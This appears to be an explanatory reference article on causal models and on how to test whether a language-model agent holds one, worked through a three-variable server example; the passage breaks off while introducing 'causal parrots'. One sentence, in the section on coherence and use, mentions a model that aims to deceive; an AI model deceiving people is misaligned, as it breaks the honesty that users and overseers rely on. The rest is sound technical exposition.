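# What it means for a language-model agent to hold a causal model, and how to test it

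## What is a causal model, and what is a language-model agent?

A causal model is a mathematical description of which parts of a system affect which others, and how. A statistical model fitted to records of a system predicts the next record assuming that nothing about the system changes, while a causal model also predicts what happens if someone changes part of it. The subject goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), computer science, econometrics, epidemiology and philosophy have contributed to it since.

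A language-model agent is a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that a program runs in a loop with tools, notes and an environment to act in. An agent that maintains a website may write that extra capacity will speed the site up. It could write this only because such sentences are common, and researchers disagree about whether text can teach a network causes at all. Stating the question precisely requires some definitions, which one small example can illustrate.

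### A server with three variables

A website runs on a server. Traffic T is high half the time and low the other half. Extra workers X, which are processes that handle requests, are on or off. An automatic scaling rule turns them on with probability 0.8 in high traffic and 0.2 in low traffic. A response Y is slow or fast, and its chance of being slow depends on traffic and workers.

| Traffic | Workers | Share of all requests | Chance of a slow response |
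|---|---|---|---|
| high | off | 0.10 | 0.9 |
| high | on | 0.40 | 0.6 |
| low | off | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| low | on | 0.10 | 0.1 |

In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The graph of this server has three arrows: from traffic to workers, from traffic to responses, and from workers to responses. Much of the information in a graph is in its missing arrows. This one has no arrow from workers to traffic, so switching workers on does not bring in visitors. Also, no unrecorded variable directly affects more than one of the three.

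A graph leaves out how strong the effects are and what form they take. A structural causal model, or SCM, supplies both. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it as four things: a set of background variables that the model does not explain, a set of variables that it does explain, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. For the server, the functions could be these:

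- T = high if U₁ < 0.5, otherwise low
- X = on if U₂ < 0.8 (when T is high) or U₂ < 0.2 (when T is low), otherwise off
- Y = slow if U₃ is below the chance in the table for that T and X, otherwise fast

Each U is an independent random number between 0 and 1. U₃ stands for everything else that can slow a response, such as a large query or a busy disk. These noise terms are the only source of randomness, so once they have values, the equations determine traffic, workers and response. The equations also determine the graph, in which each variable has an arrow coming from every other variable in its equation.

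### Seeing and doing

Suppose an engineer reads the server's log and compares requests handled with workers on and with workers off. Of the requests with workers on, 80% arrived in high traffic, because that is when the scaling rule turns workers on. Of the requests with workers off, only 20% did. The log therefore shows:

- workers on: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50
- workers off: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

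In the table, the workers make slow responses less likely at both levels of traffic, lowering the probability from 0.9 to 0.6 at one and from 0.3 to 0.1 at the other. But across all traffic, responses are slow 50% of the time with workers on and 42% of the time with them off, so the workers appear to do harm. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The engineer wants to know what would happen if somebody turned the workers on and left them on regardless of traffic. This is an intervention, written do(X = on). In the SCM, it replaces the equation for X with the constant "on" and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrow from traffic to workers.

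The arithmetic follows from a product. Each variable depends only on its parents and its own independent noise, so the probability of a complete state of the server has one factor per variable:

P(t, x, y) = P(t) · P(x | t) · P(y | t, x)

The intervention removes the factor for X, because the rule which that factor described no longer operates:

P(t, y | do(x)) = P(t) · P(y | t, x)

This is the truncated factorisation formula. In general, P(v | do(x)) is the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable outside the intervention, where paᵢ stands for the values of that variable's parents and X has the value x throughout. Adding up over the two levels of traffic gives:

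- do(X = on): 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35
- do(X = off): 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

So the workers cut slow responses by 25 percentage points, although the log seemed to show an increase of 8 points. The two calculations differ only in how they weight each level of traffic. The calculation from the log uses how common that level is among requests with the given worker setting, P(t | x), while the calculation for the intervention uses how common it is overall, P(t).

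Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example with a wider gap. In their invented population, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But 25% would survive if everybody took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. Doctors had been prescribing it mostly to patients with a natural resistance to the disease, who were likely to live anyway.

The do-operator rests on assumptions that can fail on a real server. Turning workers on must leave the model's other equations unchanged, which fails if the new processes overload a shared database. The intervention must also be well defined. "Workers on" could mean new processes on the same machine or on a fresh one, and if those have different effects, do(X = on) has no single effect. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) lists two conditions of this sort, that a treatment has no hidden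 versions and that the treatment of one unit does not affect the outcome of another.

### When a log is enough

The engineer got 35% and 60% from the log without running an experiment. Researchers call a quantity identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. More exactly, the effect of X on Y is identifiable from a graph and a log if any two SCMs that share the graph and produce the same log also give the same P(y | do(x)). When the log records traffic and there are no hidden common causes, the truncated factorisation always gives this effect.

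Without the traffic column, the log does not determine the effect of the workers. It shows only that responses were slow 50% of the time when X = on and 42% of the time when X = off. Given only this log, the chance of a slow response could be anywhere between 25% and 75% under do(X = on), and between 21% and 71% under do(X = off). The effect of the workers could therefore be anything from a fall of 46 percentage points to a rise of 54, and more rows in the log would not narrow that range. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with a hidden common cause, the same graph and identical observations, in which the probability of the outcome under do(X = 1) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

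Using the wrong graph can mislead an engineer as much as missing a column of data. Suppose a second server sits behind a device that sends visitors to whichever machine has spare workers. Its workers are on half the time, at random, and traffic is high with probability 0.8 when they are on and 0.2 when they are off. Every number in the table stays the same, so the two servers' logs are indistinguishable. But the arrow now runs from workers to traffic, and turning workers on actually raises slow responses from 42% to 50%. Even with the complete log, including traffic, an engineer needs to know which server it came from to predict the effect of turning workers on.

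The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a theorem by the computer scientist Judea Pearl that the probabilities determine the graph if the order of the variables in time is known, there are no hidden common causes, every combination of values can occur, and the graph contains no superfluous arrows. An effect can sometimes be estimated even when there is a hidden common cause. Suppose traffic affects both workers and responses, but workers affect responses only by shortening a queue, and traffic affects the queue only through the workers. An analyst can then estimate the effect of workers on the queue and of the queue on responses, and combine the two without recording traffic. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". An effect is identifiable from a given graph and given data exactly when some sequence of these rules removes every "do"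 that the data do not already cover.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Traffic in the first server is a confounder of workers and responses. It is a common cause of both, so it makes them correlate even when neither affects the other. To remove its influence, the engineer compares requests at the same level of traffic, then averages the results across levels. This is called adjustment.

A mediator is a variable on a path from cause to effect, such as the queue in the last example. The workers are also a mediator if the question is about traffic, since high traffic slows responses directly but also turns on workers, which speed them up. A variable's total effect includes every path, while its direct effect is what remains with all other variables held fixed. Nothing in the model affects traffic, so do(T = high) gives the same share of slow responses as high traffic does in the log,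 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 66%. Likewise, do(T = low) gives 26%, so the total effect is 40 percentage points. The direct effect is 60 points with workers held off (from 0.3 to 0.9) and 50 points with workers held on (from 0.1 to 0.6).

The difference can be arbitrarily large. If workers brought the high-traffic figure down to 0.1 instead of 0.6, responses would be slow 26% of the time at either level of traffic. The total effect of traffic would be zero, and traffic and slow responses would be uncorrelated in the log, although a surge with the workers off would still triple the slow responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats exact cancellation as possible but exceptional, citing a proof that in linear models it occurs in a negligible share of the possible parameter settings. This is less reassuring for engineered systems, because a scaling rule is designed to cancel the effect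 of traffic.

Whether an effect is direct also depends on which variables the model includes. In a model with three variables, the arrow from workers to responses represents a direct effect. If we add the queue as a fourth variable, that effect may run entirely through the queue.

A collider is a common effect, a variable where two arrows meet. Responses are a collider between traffic and workers. Unlike a confounder, a collider produces a false correlation when the analyst holds it fixed. Suppose the engineers toss a coin to set the workers, so that workers and traffic are independent, and then study only the slow responses, as anyone working from complaints does. High traffic accompanied 86% of the slow responses with workers on and 75% of those with workers off, so workers and traffic are correlated in this sample even though a coin set the workers. "Adjust for everything in the log" is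 therefore bad advice. The standard rule, Pearl's back-door criterion, is to adjust for variables that block every path from X to Y that starts with an arrow into X, and for none that X affects.

### What would have happened

A third kind of question is about a single past case. For example, a response was slow when traffic was high and the workers were off. Would it still have been slow if the workers had been on? *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) answers such questions in three steps.

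- Abduction: use what happened to update the noise. The response was slow in high traffic with workers off, so U₃ was below 0.9, and it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.
- Action: replace the equation for workers with X = on.
- Prediction: run the equations forward with the updated noise. In high traffic with workers on, the response is slow if U₃ is below 0.6.

The answer is 0.6 / 0.9, or 2/3. This is higher than the 0.6 for high-traffic requests in general, because a slow response is evidence that the request is awkward, and it would still be awkward with more workers on.

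That reasoning assumed one noise term affects both outcomes. Suppose instead that the extra workers run on separate machines and take over the whole request, so whatever slowed the response on the old machine doesn't affect the new ones. The SCM then has two independent noise terms, one for when the workers are off and one for when they are on. A slow response with workers off gives no information about the second term, so the probability is 0.6.

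We can't tell these two models apart using logs or experiments. Each request runs with workers either on or off, never both, so only one noise term affects it, and each term on its own has the same distribution in both models. The models therefore give the same probabilities for every observation and intervention, but different answers to the counterfactual question about this request. Experiments can still limit the range of possible answers. In high traffic, the chance of slowness is 0.9 with workers off and 0.6 with them on, so between 50% and 60% of requests would be slow both ways. Dividing by 0.9 puts the counterfactual probability between 5/9 and 2/3. The introductory essay *What is a counterfactual* uses a dice game to explain the missing information, which is whether the replay uses the same roll or a fresh one.

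Other cases leave the counterfactual far more open than the server example does. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a patient who died after taking a treatment that has no effect on average. Two of their models match in every observation and every trial, but without the treatment the patient would certainly have died in one and certainly have lived in the other. Pearl gives the example of a fire that needs both oxygen and a lit match, with a fair coin toss deciding whether each is present. Lighting a match starts a fire half the time, whether the two coins are independent or always land alike. But given that there is no fire now, a match would have started one with probability 1/3 if the coins are independent, and with probability 0 if they always land alike.

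Wang and colleagues give the general reason, which is that counterfactual quantities depend on how a unit's outcomes under different treatments are related, and nobody observes two of those outcomes for the same unit. Some statisticians conclude that such quantities are best avoided, and Philip Dawid has built a framework for causal decisions without them. An agent can decide whether to turn workers on tomorrow just by comparing 35% with 60%, but reporting whether the scaling rule was to blame for last night's failure requires the counterfactual.

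### The causal hierarchy theorem

The server has now supplied one question of each kind.

| Kind of question | Question about the server | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | How often are responses slow when workers are on? | 50% | the log |
| Interventional | How often would they be slow if someone turned workers on for good? | 35% | an experiment, or the log and the graph |
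| Counterfactual | Would this slow response have been slow with workers on? | 2/3 or 0.6 | the equations and the noise |

Pearl calls these the three rungs of a ladder. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the facts on one rung almost never settle all the facts on the rung above, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. For a given SCM, a higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every other SCM that agrees with that SCM on all the lower facts also agrees on all the higher facts. If the second rung collapsed to the first, correlations would be enough to establish causes.

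"Almost always" here means with probability one. A real number drawn at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly 0.5, but the probability of that is zero. Likewise, an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over all SCMs with the same variables could have a collapse, but the probability of that is zero because such SCMs have measure zero. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the result to the case in which a coarse model describes a more detailed system, for example by recording a count of visitors only as "high" or "low".

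Without assumptions, observations never determine all the interventional facts, a point that *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) restates in different mathematics. The server with the reversed arrow is an example. The exceptions to the theorem all lie between interventions and counterfactuals, and the clearest are deterministic systems. If every high-traffic response were slow without workers and fast with them, experiments would show what would have happened to any one of those responses, because no noise would remain. Software contains many parts like that, and engineers do not draw their systems from a smooth distribution, so the exceptions need not be rare in practice even though the theorem gives them zero probability.

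The theorem guarantees only that at least one higher-level question stays open, and it concerns what data determine without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against taking it as a general impossibility result, because adding a causal graph to a log is often enough to work out the effect of an intervention, as it was with the server. Without such assumptions, purely observational data can't settle every question about interventions, however much data or computation is available.

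### The parts of a language-model agent

At each step of an agent's loop, the surrounding program assembles a text and passes it to the language model. The model's output may include a command, such as a request for the last hour of the server's log. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text, and passes the longer text back. The loop continues until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

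Such a system can hold causal information in its weights, its context and its notes. The weights are the numbers inside the network, usually billions of them, which are set by training and normally stay the same while the agent works. They contain whatever the network learned about servers from manuals and incident reports, but not in a form people can read. The context is the text the network receives at a given step, which might include an operator's explanation that the scaling rule responds to traffic. Notes are files the agent writes, which the program can put back into the context later, so that a lesson from Monday ("compare at equal traffic") is still available on Friday.

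Tools are functions that the model can call. Some only fetch data, and some act on the environment, such as a switch for the workers. Others do causal reasoning. Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine that takes a causal question, a set of assumptions (typically a graph) and some data, and returns whether the question has a computable answer. An agent with access to such an engine could report the correct 35% even if its network did nothing but call the engine. Stored programs are code that the agent or its designers have saved. A short script containing the server's three equations would be a simulator, and anyone could overwrite the line for X and run it.

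An explicit causal model is a graph, program or simulator that the system keeps outside the network and can consult. An implicit causal model is causal information contained in the network's weights or in the way the agent acts, with no separate object that represents it. An agent can have both, and the two can be inconsistent.

What an agent can learn also depends on which variables it can observe. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) models the environment as an SCM that the agent cannot inspect, and gives the agent a causal graph of it. A variable hidden from the agent may be visible to others in the environment. In one example, an agent watches doctors choose between two treatments but does not see the patients' ages. The doctors give the better treatment only to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom recover on either treatment, so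 its recovery rate in the agent's records is zero. If all patients received it, 40% would recover, more than with the alternative.

An agent that chooses its own actions can still collect confounded data. If it switches workers on when its context shows high traffic, its record of actions will contain the same confounding as the scaling rule's. If it cannot see traffic and copies only how often the rule uses workers, which is half the time, 47.5% of responses are slow, compared with 46% under the rule. Keeping the workers on all the time would reduce this to 35%, even though responses in the log are slower when workers are on.

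## What would count as an agent holding a causal model?

An agent that keeps the server's workers on all day gets slow responses 35% of the time, which is the lowest rate it can achieve without seeing traffic. It may keep them on because it compared 35% with the 60% it would get with the workers off, because a manual recommends spare capacity, or because it never changed the default setting. Agents of all three kinds behave identically on an ordinary day, so we need more evidence to credit any of them with a causal model.

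The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation suggests a minimum requirement. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, build on Woodward and count any model as causal if it distinguishes an agent's actions from its observations. Structural causal models, several other statistical frameworks and some kinds of program qualify. A server agent would pass if it expected a different rate of slow responses when it found the workers already on than when it turned them on itself, even if it had both rates wrong.

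Five stricter criteria are worth trying on the server:

- The agent states correctly which variables cause which.
- It answers interventional and counterfactual questions correctly.
- Its choices adapt correctly when the mechanisms of its environment change.
- Its network contains a representation on which its behaviour depends.
- The system stores a model outside the network and uses it.

### Stating causes and answering questions

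Suppose the agent writes that traffic affects both workers and responses, and that workers affect responses. This account matches the graph exactly. But the same three arrows would also describe a server on which extra workers slow everything down, because the graph doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, or how large it is. The agent could write this account and still read 50% and 42% off the log and switch the workers off. Philosophers similarly distinguish knowing why from understanding why. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) repeats an example in which a child who has heard that faulty wiring caused a fire knows why the house burned but can't explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Critics who call language models "causal parrots" have this sort of knowledge in mind.

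Questions about interventions are harder to answer by repetition, since no manual gives the figures for this server. But the server has only three variables, so a table could hold all the answers. Each variable can be left alone or set to either of its two values, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 situations, including the one with no intervention. A table of the probabilities in all 27 needs 37 separate numbers. The SCM generates the same 37 from seven: the share of high traffic, two probabilities for the workers and four for slow responses. An agent that gets every question right could therefore have either the table or the seven numbers and a way to combine them.

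The table soon becomes impractical. Twenty variables with two values each give about 3.5 billion situations, while a model in which no variable has more than two parents needs at most 80 numbers.

An examiner may also not know the answer to a counterfactual question. For the slow request in the previous section, every answer from 5/9 to 2/3 is consistent with the results of every possible experiment, so marking any of them wrong would be unfair unless the question specifies how the noise works.

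### Acting differently when effects differ

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe can reduce the flow as well as a valve, but it is not an agent by this definition, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

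The same test works on the server. Suppose a software release makes the workers compete for a database, so that with the workers on, responses are slow 95% of the time in high traffic and 45% of the time in low traffic. Keeping the workers on now results in 70% slow responses, compared with 60% from switching them off. An agent that kept the workers on because of their effect on response times should now switch them off.

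The agent can adapt to the release only if it finds out about it, and Kenton and colleagues include this condition in their definition. The mouse in their example may learn of a change from repeated trials. A server agent may learn of one from a message or from its own experiments. If it has access to neither, its failure to adapt is weak evidence about its model.

They also consider systems that cannot adapt once built. If a heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. On their account, the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Likewise, the server's scaling rule alone is not an agent, because after the release it would still turn workers on in high traffic until an engineer rewrote it.

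Kenton and colleagues apply this reasoning to policies trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen. A language model's weights are usually frozen too, but its context can still change. In an essay on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that people can teach a language model things in the prompt. They treat adaptation as a matter of degree, measurable by its speed, the range of changes it covers, and regret (how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy).

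An agent might also change its behaviour for reasons other than that behaviour's effects. Kenton and colleagues check for this by cutting a decision off from everything it affects, with the agent's knowledge, and seeing whether the policy still responds to downstream changes. For example, an engineer could tell the server agent that its switch is disconnected and then tell it that the workers have become harmful. An agent that chooses settings for their effects would have no reason to move the switch, so one that moves it anyway may only have learned to associate "harmful" with "off". Kenton and colleagues' proof that such tests identify every decision and every goal assumes that agents respond optimally to all changes, which we can't assume of a language-model agent.

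A single correct choice, such as keeping the workers on, shows only that the agent expects the workers to help. A tester can learn more if the operators charge for the workers, at a price equivalent to some number of percentage points of slow responses. If traffic is high half the time, an agent with the right model keeps the workers on at any price below 25 points. The limit rises to 30 points if traffic is always high and falls to 20 if it is always low. By varying the price and the traffic, a tester can work out the workers' effect at each traffic level from the agent's choices alone, and Richens and Everitt have proved a general theorem along these lines. But these choices depend only on the difference the workers make at each traffic level. An agent that took the workers-off rates to be 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, but expected the same 30-point and 20-point improvements, would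 make the same choices.

### Inside the network and outside it

Researchers who study the internals of networks more often ask about a world model than about a causal model. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how the change depends on the agent's actions. It includes only as much detail as prediction and control need. A world model can still be wrong about causes. For example, a model fitted to the server's log without the traffic column would predict 50% slow responses after the action "workers on" and 42% after "workers off".

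Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, say that a network has a world model only if some simple function can recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activity. One such function is a probe, a small classifier trained on that activity. A network can easily meet this condition by accident, so they add others. An equally simple function of the input must not give the same result. If the prompt contains the words "traffic: high", for example, a probe that finds the traffic level has not found anything the network worked out. A simple function of the output must not give the same result either, because a network asked to report the traffic level has to represent it somewhere.

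The representation must also affect what the network does. Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to predict the next character of product reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues expect general-purpose models to have at most "local" world models, which operate on only some inputs.

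Their definition covers only the state of the world, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. A server agent could therefore meet all their conditions for representing "traffic is high" without representing anything about what workers do.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) ranks internal evidence in three tiers. Conceptual understanding means one internal feature unites many descriptions of the same thing. For example, a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers set this feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. State-of-the-world understanding means the model connects features into facts and keeps track of changes. Principled understanding means a compact circuit replaces a collection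 of memorised facts.

In the server example, the three tiers would be a feature for heavy load, a record that the load is heavy now, and a circuit that computes the rate of slow responses from traffic and workers. Even the highest tier doesn't guarantee a causal model, because a network could have an equally compact circuit that computes the log's 50% and 42%.

Freeborn (2026) proposes in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that an agent understands a property of a system if it contains an adequate model of part of that system, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable rules connect the model's terms to the real things, and the agent can derive the property from the model. This account does not give the network the same importance. On the server, the property could be the rate of slow responses, and the connecting rules would include the monitoring code that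 turns requests per minute into "high" or "low".

Freeborn develops this mainly for patterns and relations and only sketches a causal version, in which the model must represent P(p | do(X = x)) and not just P(p | X = x). The difference is large for the two servers in the previous section. The second server, whose workers attract traffic, produces exactly the same log as the first, so a model of either server tracks every pattern in the other's log but leads to the wrong advice about the other's workers.

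Freeborn's agent can be a whole system of components. This idea has a precedent in a reply to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The reply is that the person and the book together might understand Chinese, even though the person does not. To keep the standard from being too easy to meet, Freeborn counts the routines that connect a model to the world as part of the agent only if they are fixed when the system is deployed, run automatically, and contribute to what the system can do. A simulator that the agent calls whenever it must decide about workers meets these conditions, but a spreadsheet that an engineer consults afterwards to explain the agent's choice does not.

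### Coherence, accuracy, use and scope

The five criteria mix four properties, and an agent can have some of these without the others.

Coherence means that all of the agent's answers follow from one model. Suppose an agent says that when workers are on, 60% of responses are slow in high traffic and 10% in low traffic. It also says that traffic is evenly split between high and low, and that workers don't affect traffic. It must then say that 35% of responses would be slow if workers were kept on permanently. If it says 50%, its answers conflict, and a tester can show this without knowing anything about the real server.

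Accuracy means that the model matches the world. Use means that changing the model changes the agent's behaviour in the way the new model implies. Scope is the set of variables and changes that the model covers. For example, an agent's model may be accurate about workers but not cover replacing the disk.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose a similar list of criteria for deciding whether a network contains anything like beliefs. The criteria are accuracy, coherence, use and uniformity, and each comes in degrees. They give evidence that accuracy alone is not enough. Probes that classified statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy fell to 40–60% when the dataset also included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is not enough either, because "most Westerners believe this" can follow nearly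 the same logical pattern as "this is true".

Their remaining standard, uniformity, requires one representation that works the same way across all subjects. Scope is a looser requirement. A causal model of a server need not extend to medicine, but anyone who claims that an agent has such a model should state its limits.

Use is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because behaviour also depends on goals. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as much as one that aims to inform. An agent told to minimise the electricity bill would leave the workers off no matter how well it understood them.

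### A working definition

The following definition is this reference's own combination of these properties. The field has no agreed definition, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that even "world model" lacks a precise one.

Choose a set of variables V, a set of interventions I, which may include changes to mechanisms, and an error tolerance ε. An agent holds a causal model of V over I if its system contains something, M, inside the network or outside it, that meets two conditions:

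- M gives a mechanism for each variable in V that M does not take as given, and the agent's answers about every intervention in I agree to within ε with what those mechanisms jointly imply.
- Altering a mechanism in M changes the agent's answers and choices as the altered mechanism implies, given the agent's goals.

The model is also accurate if, for every intervention i in I and every event A,

|P_M(A | i) − P(A | i)| ≤ ε

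where P_M is the probability according to M and P is the real one.

For the server, we can use all three variables, the interventions do(X = on) and do(X = off), and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. An agent that predicts 37% and 58% slow responses is within that tolerance, while one that predicts the log's 50% and 42% is off by 15 and 18 points. With a tolerance of 20 points, both would count as accurate, although the second would wrongly switch the workers off. A sensible tolerance depends on the decision. Here the real gap between the two figures is 25 points, so errors below 12.5 points in each can't reverse the choice.

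The definition is easy to satisfy if the scope is small enough. An agent that remembers only "35% with workers on, 60% with them off", and acts on it, holds an accurate causal model of two variables, but it can't predict what happens when traffic doubles. The definition also leaves out counterfactuals. To answer counterfactual questions, an agent also needs noise terms in its model, and its answers can then be "accurate" only in the sense that they fall within the range that experiments allow.

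The two conditions describe a subjective model, the one the agent acts on, and only the inequality compares it with the truth. Lange and Kording think the subjective model is the right thing to study. In their view, a causal model is meant to help a limited agent act, and it is good enough if it leads to useful actions. For example, someone who flips a light switch expects the light to come on and is usually right, even without knowing the full physics of the circuit.

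A commenter on the blog version of *Discovering Agents* argued that the paper blurs the difference between a mechanism and beliefs about it. The commenter said that if nobody can set a mechanism directly, a variable that stands for it really stands for someone's belief about it, and that in the mouse example those beliefs are in the mouse's brain. The distinction is useful for testing an agent. If an engineer announces a release that never happened, the announcement changes the agent's model but not the server, so the agent's reaction shows how the model affects its behaviour.

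### Four imagined agents

Four imagined agents show how the criteria differ. The first recites what it has read about servers. The second has memorised the 27-row table in its weights, along with the correct causal account. The third has a coherent but wrong model in its network. It matches the second server, where workers attract traffic. The fourth has a network that only translates questions into calls to a stored program containing the true equations.

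| Agent | Right causal account | Right answers | Adapts correctly | Representation in the network | Stored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciter | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Lookup table | yes | yes, if listed | no | separate entries only | no |
| Wrong model | no | no | not reliably | yes | no |
| Stored program | yes | yes | if something updates the program | no | yes |

The reciter states the correct causal arrows but then answers 50% for the case where workers are permanently on. That figure would be right only if workers brought in traffic, which contradicts the arrows it stated, so the reciter is incoherent as well as inaccurate.

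The lookup table is coherent and accurate on everything it lists, but it fails when something changes. If high traffic goes from 50% to 70% of the time, an agent with the seven-number model changes one number and predicts slow responses 45% of the time with workers on and 72% with them off. The same change makes nine of the table's 27 rows wrong, and each has to be corrected separately. By the working definition, an agent with only the table holds no causal model of the three variables, because it has no mechanism to alter.

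The agent with the wrong model predicts every pattern in the log perfectly. But it expects 50% slow responses with workers on and 42% with them off, so it switches them off and gets 60%, a regret of 25 points. It also expects slow responses 75% of the time if someone forces traffic high, when the true figure is 66%. It still holds a causal model, because its answers are consistent with each other and it would turn the workers on if it became convinced that the arrow runs from traffic to workers. It also makes a prediction that can fail, since it expects 42% slow responses after switching the workers off and will see 60%.

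The agent with the stored program would lose all its ability if someone deleted the file. Whether it holds a causal model depends on what counts as the agent. The whole system, including the file, holds one by both the working definition and Freeborn's conditions, but the network alone does not. If only an engineer can edit the program, the agent resembles the thermostat, and the engineer deserves part of the credit for adapting it to a new release.

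Some real agents maintain their own program. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes one that learns how business software behaves. It changes a field in a record and looks for changes it did not make. If editing the quantity on an order line also changes the total, it writes a rule linking the two. Each rule pairs a condition with the change that follows, and the agent can add, refine or retire rules as the software changes. The language model's weights stay the same, so everything the agent discovers is in the rules, and a test limited to representations in the network would miss it.

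### Whether behaviour is enough

Many researchers object that a purely behavioural criterion is too weak. Li and colleagues note that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Beckmann and Queloz recall the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that converses intelligently by looking up each reply in an enormous table. According to this objection, if the 27-row agent passes a test of 27 questions, the test can't have measured whether the agent holds a causal model.

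Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that the test is too narrow. If a tester may reset each of the server's seven probabilities to any whole percentage, there are 101⁷, or about 107 trillion, possible servers. Nobody can give an agent a table with a row for each. If an agent is told the seven probabilities for randomly chosen servers and consistently gives the right answers, it must be calculating the answers somehow.

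Freeborn's experiment with a small network shows how unseen cases can distinguish a memorised table from a learned rule. The network trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, learning to add each pair and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right but still failed on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to nearly 100%. By then, its outputs had a compact mathematical structure that would not be expected from a memorised table.

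The reply succeeds against tables, but it covers only the changes the tester thought to include. Beckmann and Queloz report that sophisticated mechanisms and crude shortcuts coexist in the same language model, so an agent may calculate properly in familiar cases and fall back on a shortcut in others. Li and colleagues look inside networks partly because people usually want to know whether good performance will carry over to situations outside the test.

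Herrmann and Levinstein had a different reason to look inside language models. In 2024 they thought the models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, because the models only produced text and did no long-term planning. Agents that run experiments and operate servers provide much more behaviour to examine, but behaviour alone still can't show whether a correct answer came from the network, the notes or a stored program. To find out, a tester has to alter one of them and see whether the agent's choice about the workers changes. For example, the tester could raise the two rates the stored program uses when the workers are on from 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.95 and 0.45. An agent that relies on the program should then switch the workers off.

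## Can a system trained on text learn causes?

A language model acquires most of what is in its weights by learning to predict the next word of existing text, and it doesn't intervene on anything during that training. One argument that such a system can't learn causes is that text is passively collected data, and by the causal hierarchy theorem such data almost never settles every question about the effects of interventions. On this argument, no amount of text will teach a model what would happen if somebody intervened.

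Lange and Kording argue more generally that scale is not enough. For example, students who spend the least time on problem sets tend to get the highest grades, but collecting the same two measurements from more students wouldn't show whether struggling students should work less. Finding out requires either an expert who can rule out some causal models or a different kind of data, such as the results of interventions. This is correct, but text contains a lot of expert knowledge and many reports of interventions. The argument therefore depends on whether text is passive data in the sense the theorem requires.

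*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) bases a different version of the argument on word order. Its example is the sentence "Because it rained, the ground is wet, causing people to walk carefully". In the causal graph, careful walking has one parent, the wet ground. A language model conditions on every earlier word, including "rained", so the paper concludes that it models correlations between words rather than causes.

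This version is weak, because we can factor the same distribution in any order. On the server, P(t) · P(x | t) · P(y | t, x) and P(x) · P(t | x) · P(y | t, x) give the same probability for every state, although only the first product follows the arrows. A network can also learn that "rained" makes no difference once it has read "wet". The real difficulty is that records of a system don't contain the arrows, whatever order we read them in.

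### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept the theorem but find a "loop hole" in it. The data can contain the causal assumptions that observations normally lack. Someone could learn that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both in many places and fitting a causal model, or by reading it in Wikipedia. The researchers count only the first as understanding.

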